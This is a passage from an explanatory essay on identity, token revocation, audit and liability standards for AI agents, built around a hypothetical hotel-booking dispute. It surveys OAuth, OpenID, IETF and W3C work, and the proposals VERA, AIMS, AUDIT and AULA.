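Keisner and Hobbs compare a KYA-OS credential to a power of attorney. A company handling a house sale can accept the document from an attorney it has never met, because the document names the client, the attorney and what the attorney may do. They argue that a service can likewise verify an agent "without any advance coordination".

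The comparison leaves out the notary. The company accepts the document because a notary checked who signed it and the law decides who can be a notary. But anyone can create a DID and sign a credential that names Ana. The hotel can verify the signature offline in a fraction of a second without knowing whether the signer had any connection to her. To rely on the credential, the hotel needs a list of issuers it trusts, and someone has to maintain that list.

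AP2 acknowledges that if agent providers sign the mandates, every merchant and payment company has to decide which providers to trust. If users sign with a credential from their bank, merchants only have to trust the banks, and one credential works with many agents. User signing also seems better for Ana, since she could change assistants and the hotel would still accept her credential. Card networks already connect banks with merchants they have no direct relationship with, so trusted issuers already exist for payments.

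KYA-OS has to work for calendars and medical records too, where nothing similar exists across companies. Vouched's answer is to verify the people and businesses behind agents and to run a public registry with trust scores. That could work, but services would depend on the registry's operator to judge agents fairly. Sporny asked what would happen if a company filed false reports against a competitor. Hobbs replied that bad reports lose weight over time and that reports from partners with a track record count for more.

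## Withdrawing authority from an agent

A user may withdraw an agent's authority while the agent still has a valid token. Suppose Ana's assistant gets a new access token for her calendar at 3:00, and at 3:10 she removes the assistant on the calendar provider's settings page. The provider's authorization server can record her decision immediately, but the calendar will keep accepting the token until it expires or the calendar receives notice of the withdrawal.

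The standards offer five ways for that access to end:

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Who has to act on it | When access ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry | Nobody; the server sets the time in advance | The service, by checking the time | When the token's lifetime runs out |
| Revocation endpoint | The client that holds the token | The authorization server | At once for services that check with the server, later for others |
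| Introspection (a live check) | Anyone whose withdrawal the authorization server records | The service, by asking the server | At the next request, or when a stored answer runs out |
| Shared signals | A cooperating company, such as an identity provider | Each company that subscribes | When the message arrives and the recipient acts on it |
| Status list | The issuer of the credential | Each service that checks the credential | When the service next downloads the list |

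Expiry is the most dependable of the five methods because it works even if nobody notices a problem or sends a message. The other four require someone to start the process and someone else to respond.

### Revocation by the client

Users can't use OAuth's revocation standard themselves. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an endpoint where a client can ask the authorization server to cancel a token. The server refuses if it didn't issue the token to that client. The standard is meant for an app to cancel its own tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls the app, so that nobody can abuse the tokens later.

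Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that resource owners may also revoke access, but treat this as separate from their mechanism and don't define how it works. Ana therefore needs the settings page, which OAuth 2.1 only recommends. Her assistant could have a "disconnect" button that sends the revocation request for her, but that helps only if she still trusts the assistant's maker.

The effect of revocation also depends on which token the client cancels. Servers MUST support revoking refresh tokens and SHOULD support revoking access tokens. If the assistant cancels only its access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and the assistant could then use it to get another access token.

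*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting an outside party, such as a security tool or an employer's identity provider, tell an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server MUST cancel the refresh tokens and make the user sign in again, but here too, cancelling access tokens is only a SHOULD. A success code means that revocation has begun, and the caller can learn that it has finished only if the server supports an optional notification.

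The request covers every app the user has connected, which is appropriate when an account is stolen or an employee has left. It would be a drastic way for Ana to remove one assistant. The proposal is an individual draft whose February version expired on 29 August 2026.

### Ten minutes into a 60-minute token

Suppose the calendar validates tokens locally, checking the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. Ana's assistant got a 60-minute token at 3:00, so after she withdraws consent at 3:10, it can keep using the calendar for up to 50 minutes. If it makes a request every ten seconds, it can make about 300 more.

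*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for this kind of exposure with the formula v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of requests, TTL is the token's lifetime and δ is the time a withdrawal takes to spread. At six requests a minute and δ = 0, a 60-minute token allows 360 requests in the worst case. Ana's figure is 300 because ten of the 60 minutes have already passed.

One remedy is a shorter token lifetime. If access tokens last five minutes and the server cancels the refresh token when Ana withdraws consent, the assistant keeps its access for at most five more minutes, depending on when its current token expires. If the server doesn't cancel the refresh token, the assistant can keep renewing its access.

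The other remedy is a live check, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), in which a service sends a token to the authorization server to check the token's current state. The reply must include a field called `active`, which is false if the token has expired or the resource owner has revoked it. The service may store the reply for a while to reduce traffic, but the assistant can still use a revoked token during that time.

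The table below compares four arrangements. It assumes that assistants renew their tokens only when they expire, that expiry times are spread evenly, and that the calendar refuses any token it can't check.

| Arrangement | Access left after withdrawal | Further requests | Messages to the authorization server per hour, per assistant | Effect of a ten-minute server outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
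| 60-minute token, local validation | Up to 50 minutes | About 300 | 1 | About one assistant in six loses access |
| 5-minute token, local validation | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 30 | 12 | All lose access within five minutes |
| 60-minute token, live check stored for one minute | Up to 1 minute | Up to 6 | 61 | All lose access within a minute |
| 60-minute token, live check on every request | None | None | 361 | All lose access at their next request |

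For a provider with a million active assistants, the first arrangement means about 280 messages a second, the second about 3,300, and the last about 100,000. The last also makes the calendar only as reliable as the authorization server. A provider could let the calendar accept unchecked tokens during an outage, but withdrawals wouldn't take effect until it ended.

Richer recommends choosing how long to store replies according to how sensitive the service is. A hotel could also vary its checks by request, validating searches locally and making a live check only before taking a payment. This adds little traffic because payments are rare. It seems best for Ana's trip, since a few more searches after she withdraws the agent's authority would do her little harm.

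When the calendar checks a token live, the server SHOULD NOT explain why the token is inactive, because doing so might reveal too much about the server's records. The calendar's response to the assistant therefore can't show whether the token expired or Ana withdrew it. If the assistant treats the token as expired, it might send Ana another consent screen minutes after she withdrew the token.

### Signals between companies

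With introspection, the service checks whether a token is still valid. Under the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), the company that knows about a change sends the others a signed message. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) allows the sender to push messages to recipients or let them collect the messages at intervals.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what the messages can report, such as a revoked session or a change in a user's risk level. The OpenID Foundation has approved both specifications as final, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*.

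CAEP fits a company's security decisions better than a user's change of mind. None of its eight event types covers a user who withdraws consent from one application. The closest is "session revoked", but if the message identifies the session only by Ana's name, the recipient may sign out both her and her assistant. In the sample messages that give a cause for revoking a session, the cause is a policy. In one, a device no longer meets the company's rules.

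The event definitions also set no deadline for delivery. In the sample messages, the session ended 168 seconds before the sender created the message. Those values are made up, but they show that a valid message can report an event almost three minutes old. If the recipient collects its messages every five minutes, the delay is longer.

The AIMS draft makes subscribing to these signals optional, but it requires any recipient to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" and to stop relying on stored decisions. This duty therefore applies only to companies that chose to subscribe, and the draft doesn't define "undue delay".

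The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for three kinds of event, including session revocation. A company can comply without supporting all three, so one that advertises compliance might not act when a session is revoked.

### Status lists for credentials

Withdrawing a verifiable credential is a different problem because its issuer may not know which services will receive it. The sample KYA-OS delegation credential lasts seven days. If Ana withdraws it on the first day and the hotel checks only the signature and expiry date, the agent can keep using it there for almost a week.

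A status list solves this without requiring the issuer to contact every hotel. The issuer gives each credential a position in a list and publishes the list online. To withdraw a credential, the issuer changes the value at its position. The hotel downloads the list and checks the value at the position given in the credential. The same method works for ordinary access tokens, and Parecki suggests the IETF's draft Token Status List for tokens that services validate locally.

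The list is efficient because one download covers many credentials, and the hotel can keep using its last copy if the issuer's website is down. But that copy may be out of date, so a hotel that downloads the list once a day could accept Ana's withdrawn credential for up to 24 hours after the issuer updates the list.

Ana also can't change the list herself. If the company that provides her assistant also issued the credential, she has to ask that company to change the list.

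### Why the hotel agent can keep going

Revoking the assistant's access on the settings page may not affect the hotel agent. Suppose the hotel agent exchanged the assistant's token for one of its own at 3:05, and the new token also lasts an hour. When Ana revokes the assistant's access at 3:10, the hotel agent's token still has 55 minutes left.

The token exchange standard allows a new token to keep working after the old token is revoked. Jones and colleagues write that an exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". For example, renewing the old token isn't expected to extend the new one. They say that passing on a revocation may be desirable but leave it to each implementation. If the server has also given the hotel agent a refresh token, the agent's access may last longer than 55 minutes.

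An operator that issues both tokens can record that they are linked and cancel them together. This is harder when different companies issue them. If the hotel's own authorization server issued the second token, Ana's provider can't cancel it. A live check wouldn't help, because the hotel would query its own server, which would report the token as active unless someone had notified it of Ana's decision.

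Cancelling a token in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also cancels every token derived from it. An attempt to use a derived token after the cancellation failed. Cancelling tokens this way would work in Ana's case only if her calendar provider, the search company and the hotel all used the same broker.

### Revoking one link in the chain

Cancelling everything below a revoked token can also go too far. Suppose two assistants have authorised the same hotel agent to book rooms for Ana:

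```
Ana → trip assistant → hotel agent → payment agent
Ana → work assistant → hotel agent
```

Suppose a trip assistant and a work assistant have each given a hotel agent permission to book, and the hotel agent has delegated payment to a payment agent. If the trip assistant withdraws its permission, the hotel agent should still be able to book for the work assistant. A "tree cascade", which revokes an agent and everything below it, would cut off both the hotel agent and the payment agent. A cascade that covers only one company's systems can revoke too little. If only the trip assistant had given permission, both agents should lose their authority, but the cascade would miss the payment agent if another company ran it.

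VERA treats the delegations as a graph, in which each arrow is an "edge", and works out who should lose authority when someone removes an edge. For a graph G and a removed edge e, the agents to revoke are:

```
reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

Here `reach` means every agent that a chain of valid delegations connects to a trusted starting point, in this case Ana. The backslash means "except". The revoked agents are therefore those that had a path from Ana before the change and have none afterwards. If the trip assistant withdraws its permission, no agent is revoked, because the hotel agent still has a path through the work assistant.

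Software has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If both assistants withdraw at once and the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds a surviving path each time, so the hotel agent keeps authority that neither assistant still grants. When Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

VERA was also tested in LangGraph on 25 combinations of workflow and input, each run 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one source. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals, a tree cascade revoked exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and a cascade limited to one company did so 49.0% of the time. The limited cascade failed in all 880 cases where the correct revocations crossed a company boundary.

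VERA was correct every time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the formula defines the correct answer. The other methods' failures are more informative, but they don't show how often agents share authority in real use because the researchers chose the workflows.

VERA uses signed records, so a hotel can check a revocation without contacting a central server. With 2,000 agents, the check took less than half a second, and a service needs to run it only when a revocation arrives. But the proof contains about two-thirds as much data as the full graph, so the hotel could learn about agents unrelated to its booking.

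The design also gives Ana less control than the diagram suggests. The company behind the delegating agent has to sign the withdrawal, so she can't herself cut the link between her trip assistant and the hotel agent. VERA also lets an agent keep its authority as long as any path to it survives, which may not be what she wants. If she wants to remove the hotel agent because an attacker controls it, the path through the work assistant should end too. Liu and colleagues agree that revoking the whole agent is appropriate when its key has been stolen, but someone still has to recognise which situation applies.

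VERA also does not describe how a revocation reaches the services that need it. RFC 7009 acknowledges a possible delay between servers and asks implementers to minimise it, but sets no limit. Neither document measures the time between a user withdrawing authority and a service accepting its last request from the agent. VERA's half-second and the 2.6 microseconds that Dantuluri and Sundi report for each decision by their broker are computing times. Delivering the revocation could take much longer.

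### Short lifetimes and automatic renewal

One response to these problems is to make credentials expire quickly instead of revoking them. Kasselman and colleagues describe the short-lived credentials that identify agents as "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". One advantage is that the issuer doesn't have to find every service that might accept a credential.

But software renews short-lived credentials automatically. An agent with a five-minute credential renews it 288 times a day and keeps its access for as long as the issuer approves the renewals. To stop the agent, someone has to tell the issuer to refuse the next one. This is still revocation, but it is easier because only the issuer has to be told, not every service.

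The checks at each renewal don't remove the need for that message. They may detect that someone has changed the agent's code or moved it to an unapproved machine, but they don't detect that Ana has changed her mind, so an agent that has worked as designed will still pass.

When a user withdraws an agent's authority, her decision has to reach the authorization server that issues tokens in her name. Refusing the agent's identity credential would be the wrong response, because the agent may have thousands of other customers. An employer that manages MCP connections centrally likewise has to make its identity provider refuse the next request.

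The draft describes shared signals as well as expiry, so short lifetimes are best understood as a way to limit the damage when a revocation arrives late or not at all.

### Revoking, halting and undoing

Even if revocation works perfectly and the calendar refuses the assistant's first request after 3:10, the assistant is still running. It may have a token for the airline and a copy of the appointments it read at 3:05. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that stored results can remain after an agent loses access to their source, and that an agent can continue a delegated task after the agent that assigned it has changed its plan.

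Ana may want three different things when she says "stop":

| What she wants | Who can do it | What the standards cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw access, so that services refuse the agent's next request | The user, client, issuer or authorization server, depending on the mechanism | Much of this, with gaps in timing and across delegation chains |
| Halt the agent, so that it stops working | Whoever runs the agent | Very little; the AIMS draft recommends responses such as ending local sessions and discarding stored tokens after a security signal |
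| Undo what the agent did | Usually the service that carried out the action | Nothing in the revocation standards |

Neither halting an agent nor revoking its access is enough on its own. If Ana closes the assistant without revoking its access, a scheduled job could start it again with the same refresh token. If she revokes its calendar access without halting it, it can keep working with its other tokens and the data it already has. To stop the whole trip, she needs to do both, and someone also has to reach the hotel agent.

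Withdrawing access in the middle of a task can lead an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the hotel agent sends a booking just before it loses access, and the connection fails before the hotel replies. The agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and it can no longer check. If it still has another valid token and tries again, Ana may pay for two rooms. Zhou and Zhang cite such retries as a reason to check authority throughout a task, not only at the first call.

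The same applies to actions that wait in a queue. If the hotel accepts a booking at 3:05 and charges the card at 6:00, Ana's withdrawal at 3:10 comes after the booking but before the charge. The hotel could use introspection to check the token again before charging, but it would have to choose to build that check.

Revoking the assistant's access doesn't reverse a charge the hotel has already made to Ana's card. Whether she gets a refund for the €535 room depends on the hotel's terms and her card's rules. If the assistant told the hotel she would arrive late because of a medical appointment, the hotel can delete the message, but its staff may still remember it. A limit she set earlier, such as allowing only rooms with free cancellation, would protect her better than any of the five ways to end access.

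## What audit records can show about responsibility

Suppose the hotel agent paid €535 for the non-refundable room at 3:06, four minutes before Ana withdrew her consent. The room is an hour from her meeting, and in the morning she wants a refund. The hotel, the search company and the company behind her assistant would each prefer that the fault lay with one of the others. How much any of them can prove depends on what their software recorded that night.

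### One payment under the AIMS draft

Kasselman and colleagues describe the ability to observe agents as "a security control". Under their draft, companies that deploy agents MUST be able to reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. The logs must be "tamper-evident", meaning that nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace. The draft lists seven kinds of information but doesn't define a format, so the hotel's entry for Ana's payment might look like this:

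| Required information | Entry for Ana's payment |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's authenticated identifier | `spiffe://travel.example/hotel-agent` |
| The user or system it acted for, when present | `ana@example.com` |
| The resource or tool | `https://api.hotel.example/payments` |
| The action requested and the decision | Pay €535; allowed |
| The time, and an identifier that links related events | 15 January 2027, 03:06:12; `trip-7f31` |
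| Any security check or risk level that influenced the decision | Credential check passed; no warnings |
| Any revocation or other response, and its cause | None |

This answers some questions in a dispute. The search company can't easily deny that its agent made the payment, and the recorded time shows the payment came before Ana's withdrawal.

The entry is less informative about what the agent was allowed to do. The list includes the decision but not the permission behind it, so the hotel could write "allowed" without mentioning the €540 limit. The list also leaves out the assistant that passed the task on and how Ana gave her approval. The hotel would write the same entry whether she had approved this exact room on her phone or an automatic policy had let the payment through. The general duty to reconstruct the agent's authority arguably covers all of this, but a company could fill in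 every item on the list and still lack this information.

Nothing on the list shows what Ana understood or why the model chose this hotel. The search company could also save the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not include what determined the choice.

The draft recommends judging compliance by comparing an agent's recorded behaviour with the deploying company's own policy. By that standard, the search company's agent complied if the company has no rule about non-refundable rooms.

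### Agents that sign in as their users

The hotel's entry is useful only if the agent signed in as itself instead of impersonating Ana. In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (March 2026), members of a community group report that private equity firms let AI assistants sign in to email and SharePoint as partners of the firm while researching mergers, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters.

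If one of those agents wrongly rejects a claim, the log lists the adjuster as the person who rejected it. The adjuster could take the blame for a decision they never saw. An adjuster who did make a bad decision could also blame the agent, and the insurer couldn't tell from the log which had happened.

The response doesn't estimate how many firms do this, and its claim that investigators can't tell the two apart is too strong for some cases. Opening 300 files in a minute from a data centre's internet address is not the work of a human adjuster. But an agent that works at a normal pace on the adjuster's own laptop may leave no such clues. Even with clues, guessing from speed is a poor substitute for having the agent's name in the log.

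Like NIST, the group wants every agent to have its own identity, and it wants every log entry to include that identity and a verifiable link to the agent's principal. The permission details it lists for logging include who issued each permission, its scope, the service it was for, when it was valid, and whether anyone later narrowed it. These details would fill most of the gaps in the AIMS entry. They matter more when tokens are short-lived, which the group also recommends, because once a five-minute token expires, the log may be the only evidence that it existed.

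An agent that serves several people is harder to record. The OpenID Foundation response gives the example of an assistant in a Slack channel whose twelve members have different permissions. The AIMS list has one item for the user, and current frameworks provide no way to determine whose permissions apply.

In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), the OpenID Foundation asks NIST to point companies towards practical standards instead of imposing prescriptive mandates. If NIST agrees, firms whose agents sign in as partners or adjusters will be free to continue.

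### Separate logs

Even if every agent signs in as itself, each company normally keeps its own log. The assistant's company might record sending a task to a hotel-search tool at 3:02, the search company might record completing job 88213 at 3:06, and the hotel might record receiving €535. Even if all three entries are accurate, nobody may be able to work out from them what went wrong.

An investigator with all three logs would still need to match their entries. Matching them by time and price might work when there are few bookings, but it is unreliable when the search company makes hundreds a minute. The AIMS draft recommends linking events across services and letting operators reconstruct the whole chain, but it doesn't define how companies should share the identifiers this requires.

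*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes almost the same dispute. A user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. The user's agent, the booking agency's agent and the airline's agent were all involved, and the user can't tell which one to blame when asking for a refund. The paper points out that ordinary logs typically contain events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or approved.

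### Linking a request to a payment

In the proposed architecture, each participant writes its own records and passes a common identifier along with the task. Each record is one of four types. Interaction records cover what passes between the user and the agent, such as requests or approvals. Delegation records cover one party giving authority to another. Authorization transition records cover changes in what an agent may do, and action records cover what happened at a service.

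For Ana's room, the records might form this chain:

| Record | Who might write it | Content | Previous record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `int-001`, interaction | The assistant's app | "Arrange my trip, keep it under 900 euros" | None |
| `auth-001`, authorization transition | The authorization server | Hotel bookings allowed up to €540, after the user approved | `int-001` |
| `del-001`, delegation | The assistant | The hotel agent may book until 4:05 | `auth-001` |
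| `act-001`, action | The hotel | Room booked and paid for: €535, no refund | `del-001` |

An auditor starts with the payment and follows the references back to Ana's request. Suppose she also told the assistant to ask her before booking anything she couldn't cancel. If that instruction appears in the first record but not in the delegation record, the assistant failed to pass it on. If it appears in both, the hotel agent ignored it. If it appears in neither, the records don't show that either agent broke a rule, and the companies can only argue about whether a competent agent should have asked anyway.

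This is a big improvement on three unconnected logs, and it builds on the nested `act` claims that some tokens already carry. But the chain is useful only if its records are accurate. The assistant's app writes the record of what Ana asked for, so the main evidence of her wishes comes from a company she may be complaining about. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want a record of any action that an agent should have referred to a human but didn't. An agent that didn't recognise that it should ask is unlikely to write that record, so somebody else would have to notice.

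The draft isn't consistent about who writes action records either. Its overview assigns them to the agent, but it later calls for services to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The second approach is better for Ana because the hotel can check the agent's account against its own record.

The sample token also contradicts the text, which says the user is the subject of any token issued for a task. The subject in the sample is `agent-42`, so an auditor who relied on that field would find the agent instead of the user, Ana. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and formats as placeholders, and most of the detailed specifications are still on a list of possible future work.

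### Attestation and transparency receipts

After Ana complains, the search company might be tempted to edit its records. The architecture has two optional protections, which deal with different problems.

The first is attestation, which attaches evidence about the record's origin. It ranges in strength from the agent or service signing its own claim to a separate verifier checking evidence about the computer and software that produced the record. With the strongest form, the auditor can find out which program was running at 3:06 and how it was configured. That would help the auditor check a claim by the search company that it was using an approved version of its agent.

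The second is a transparency log, which lets companies add records but not remove them. The log's operator returns a signed receipt for each record. If the search company registers a record of a €535 non-refundable booking and later produces one that describes a refundable room, the receipt won't match it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz summarise the difference as two questions: "is this record authentic?" and "did this record exist as claimed?" A record can pass both tests and still be wrong. If the agent misdescribes the room before registering the record, the receipt only preserves the misdescription. A receipt also can't reveal a record that the company never registered.

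It matters who runs the auditing service. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that an agent's records of itself can't provide evidence that outsiders have to accept, and that accountability requires an independent service. But they also allow the agent's host to do the recording, and describe an alternative in which each agent keeps its own records. They acknowledge that both arrangements require more trust in the agent's operator, and suggest a transparency log as protection when the host does the recording. A company could have the host do the recording because it is cheaper, leave out the optional log, and still advertise that it follows the architecture.

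The architecture also doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of all the companies colluding. It works after the event, so none of these records would have stopped the payment.

### The AUDIT proposal

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to set up a working group called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) to develop the architecture. They published the first version of the architecture in May 2026 and asked for comments on a draft charter within days, because the deadline for requesting a session at the next IETF meeting was that Friday.

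Thomas Fossati of Linaro replied that there was "quite a lot of overlap" with the existing groups for OAuth, workload identity (WIMSE), attestation (RATS) and transparency logs (SCITT). He thought this was both good and bad, and suggested telling those groups about the plan. Birkholz did so in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). Mirja and Henk, who signed the message to the OAuth group with their first names, wrote that AUDIT would probably depend on that group's delegation work.

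Sweeney (2026) objected instead that the charter neglects consumers. Sweeney is building a product for delegating credentials and describes agents that shop across many retail sites for one person. Some of those sites don't use OAuth and identify a customer only by a browser cookie, so they receive no evidence that the customer delegated anything. Sweeney asked for evidence that works without OAuth, and for guidance on chains where some steps use cookies or API keys. This seems to me the more serious objection for someone like Ana, whose hotel may well have an ordinary website and no authorization server.

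The formal request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), named six overlapping groups, two more than Fossati had. It described only a data model for records as entirely new. The rest would adapt or extend existing protocols, so it is reasonable to ask why the existing groups couldn't do the work. The best answer is that a dispute like Ana's involves a conversation, a permission and a payment, and each existing group covers only part of it.

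Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May and revised it twice. The IETF declined it on 6 July. The request's public history includes no reason, so it is unclear whether the overlap affected the decision.

AUDIT got its "Birds of a Feather" session four months later, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF uses these sessions to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to start new work. The agenda reserved 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter and did not allow presentations of particular solutions. The session began with related work and included a talk on the difference between logging and auditing. Jonathan Rosenberg presented one of the three use cases, which was about end users. Flanagan lists the session among those at the meeting that dealt with identifying agents. A session like this can't create a working group by itself, and as far as public records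 show, AUDIT was still a proposal at the start of December.

### From traceability to liability

If such a group forms, its draft charter would bar it from defining "auditing policies or compliance frameworks". The group would provide technical building blocks, and others would decide what companies have to do with them. Its stated aim is nevertheless "auditing and accountability", which are different things. Traceability means being able to tell which software did what, and on whose authority. Accountability means that a person or company has to answer for the result. Liability is the legal form of accountability, and often means having to pay.

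NIST has also treated these as separate problems. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it asked how organisations could keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and intent, and then how they could maintain accountability when a human had approved an action. The AIMS draft mostly addresses the first question, and its audit and compliance sections don't assign liability. The architecture cites financial rules that require companies to be able to attribute and audit transactions. It has an auditor compare the records with the user's intent and the authority in force, but doesn't specify who owes Ana €535 if they don't match.

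Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent exceeds its user's budget or buys something the user told it not to buy. Flanagan says that knowing who was involved and what authority they had would "presumably help". A log can do little more than that, because two people can agree on every entry and still disagree about who should pay. The hotel could argue that it charged an authorised agent the advertised price. Ana could argue that the search company should have known that a business traveller might need to cancel.

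*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) accepts that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but argues that they can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". For example, a log may show that an employee's approval gave an agent access to a client's files, but not whether the employee had any right to grant that access.

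Their solution is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Agents would go on a register, and each entry would name at least one person or company that the law can hold responsible. Software-readable legal documents, such as contracts, would govern each agent, and a system would check the agent's actions against them in real time. The documents could also refer to the laws in force at the time. If the hotel accepted only registered agents, it would know who was responsible for this one before taking the booking. A contract between the companies could also specify in advance who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions.

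AULA is one of several positions, and courts have already assigned responsibility for AI systems without a register. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, also in 2024, a US court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues also argue that companies can't escape liability by saying agents are unpredictable, since everyone knows they are.

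These cases weaken the claim that new infrastructure is essential. But the customer in *Moffatt* knew which company to sue because the chatbot was on the airline's own website, whereas Ana may not know that the search company exists. Blycha and colleagues expect courts to be too slow and poorly equipped to trace agents' actions on a large scale. A register would help with finding the right company. It would help less with deciding whether the agent should have asked about cancellation, because somebody would first have had to write that duty into a contract. The companies would probably draft those contracts and might well try to make Ana bear the loss.

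Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some ordinary legal liability would remain under AULA and that people outside the scheme would be a problem. They also list testing it in practice as an open question. Linked records and existing law are probably enough for a dispute over one hotel room, if Ana can get the records.

### Detailed records and privacy

The architecture stores important records for retrieval by "an authorized auditor" and leaves the access rules to later work. Ana could have the most reason to read the chain and still be unable to see it.

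The records that would best support her complaint might also show other people too much, because they contain her request, her budget and perhaps the reason for her trip. Flanagan worries that records of agents' work can reveal what people are trying to achieve and which decisions they are willing to delegate, as well as what they did. An agent's log might show that its user has a disability or is working out whether they can afford to retire.

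Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that audit records are unusually revealing and suggest several protections. A company could register only a hash of a conversation and store the conversation elsewhere. Each service could see a different identifier for the same user, or the identifiers could be encrypted so that only a particular auditor can read them. When a task passes from one company to another, the first company could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code and keep the key to it.

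Each protection makes an investigation harder. If the first company loses its key or refuses to cooperate, the hotel's auditor can't trace the booking back to the assistant. If the company deletes Ana's conversation, the hash proves only that some conversation existed. Hashing also doesn't keep short messages very private, because someone who suspects what Ana typed can hash that sentence and check for a match, unless the software added random data before hashing her message. Even a receipt with no readable content shows that an interaction took place and when.

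The AIMS draft has a simpler protection. Following existing OAuth advice, Kasselman and colleagues want services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. Investigators lose almost nothing, because they can still match the entries, but anyone who steals the log doesn't get working tokens.

How much to record should depend on what is at stake. A payment that Ana can't reverse justifies keeping her instruction, the limits she approved and the terms the agent accepted, at least until the deadline for disputing the charge. When the assistant only checks whether she is free on Tuesday, it is enough to record the time of the check and the permission used, and keeping a permanent copy of her appointments would do her more harm than good. The AIMS draft requires the same minimum information in both cases and lets each company decide how long to keep it.

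## Who writes the standards and what they leave open

The standards leave many decisions to companies, including how long the hotel keeps its log. The people who write a standard decide what it requires and what it leaves open. Most of the documents that affect Ana's trip come from five organisations: the IETF, the W3C, the OpenID Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation (which hosts MCP) and the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF, which hosts KYA-OS).

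### Who can take part

| Body | Who can take part | Who pays | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society | Working groups by rough consensus, then the wider IETF |
| W3C | Member organisations and invited experts in working groups; anyone in community groups | Mainly member organisations | Working groups, followed by review by the members and the public |
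| OpenID Foundation | Anyone who signs its contribution agreement | Members | Working groups write the text; members vote on final specifications |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can propose a change to MCP on GitHub | Member companies | MCP's maintainers on technical matters; a board on the budget |
| DIF | People and organisations that accept its membership and intellectual property terms | Members and sponsors | Its working groups |

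All five publish their draft specifications, so Ana could read one and comment before it became final. Contributing text usually involves some paperwork. For instance, anyone may speak on calls of the W3C's Credentials Community Group, but according to the W3C minutes, substantial contributors have to sign an intellectual property agreement.

The IETF has the most open written rules of the five. Farrel and Crocker (2014) explain in *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* that no individual has special authority over a group's documents. The group decides by rough consensus, which requires clear and strong agreement but not unanimity. On simpler matters, a chair may state what the group seems to think and ask for objections. This saves time, but it treats silence as agreement, which favours people who read every message.

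Even regular participants find it hard to keep up with the volume of messages and drafts. The IETF's public archive shows 40 messages on the WIMSE group's list alone between 28 August and 8 September 2026. George Fletcher has co-written several OAuth drafts, but in June he asked the OAuth group how it should choose among the many drafts about AI because there was "too much for one person to read", according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026).

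The groups also depend on each other, so following just one isn't enough. The Model Context Protocol's *IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) page encouraged people who work on MCP's authorization rules to attend the OAuth sessions in July and report back. Companies that sell identity software can pay several people to follow OAuth, WIMSE, MCP and the OpenID Foundation at the same time. A consumer organisation with one technical employee could comment on a single draft but would struggle to follow all four.

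### How AIMS became a working-group draft

The AIMS draft is a good example of how this works, because its whole path is recent and mostly public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 March | Four authors post the first version |
| March | They ask an IETF session whether the draft belongs with an area director, an existing group or a new one |
| 3 June | The WIMSE group discusses it at an online meeting |
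| 6 July | Six authors post the last individual version |
| 20 July | The authors ask WIMSE to adopt it, and a chair promises a call for adoption |
| By 9 September | WIMSE has adopted it, and a group draft has replaced it |

The first four authors worked for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Nick Steele of OpenAI and Aaron Parecki of Okta joined in later versions. Most of these companies sell identity or security products, and OpenAI makes agents. In a message to the OAuth group, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) invited comments and said they had also notified WIMSE and a mailing list on agent-to-agent communication.

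Ni and Liu (2026), both of Huawei, had posted an updated draft on a similar subject, *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, two days earlier. AIMS differed in its claim that agents needed very little new technology. Lombardo describes the problem as an "assembly gap" instead of a standards gap, meaning that the parts existed but nobody had explained how to combine them.

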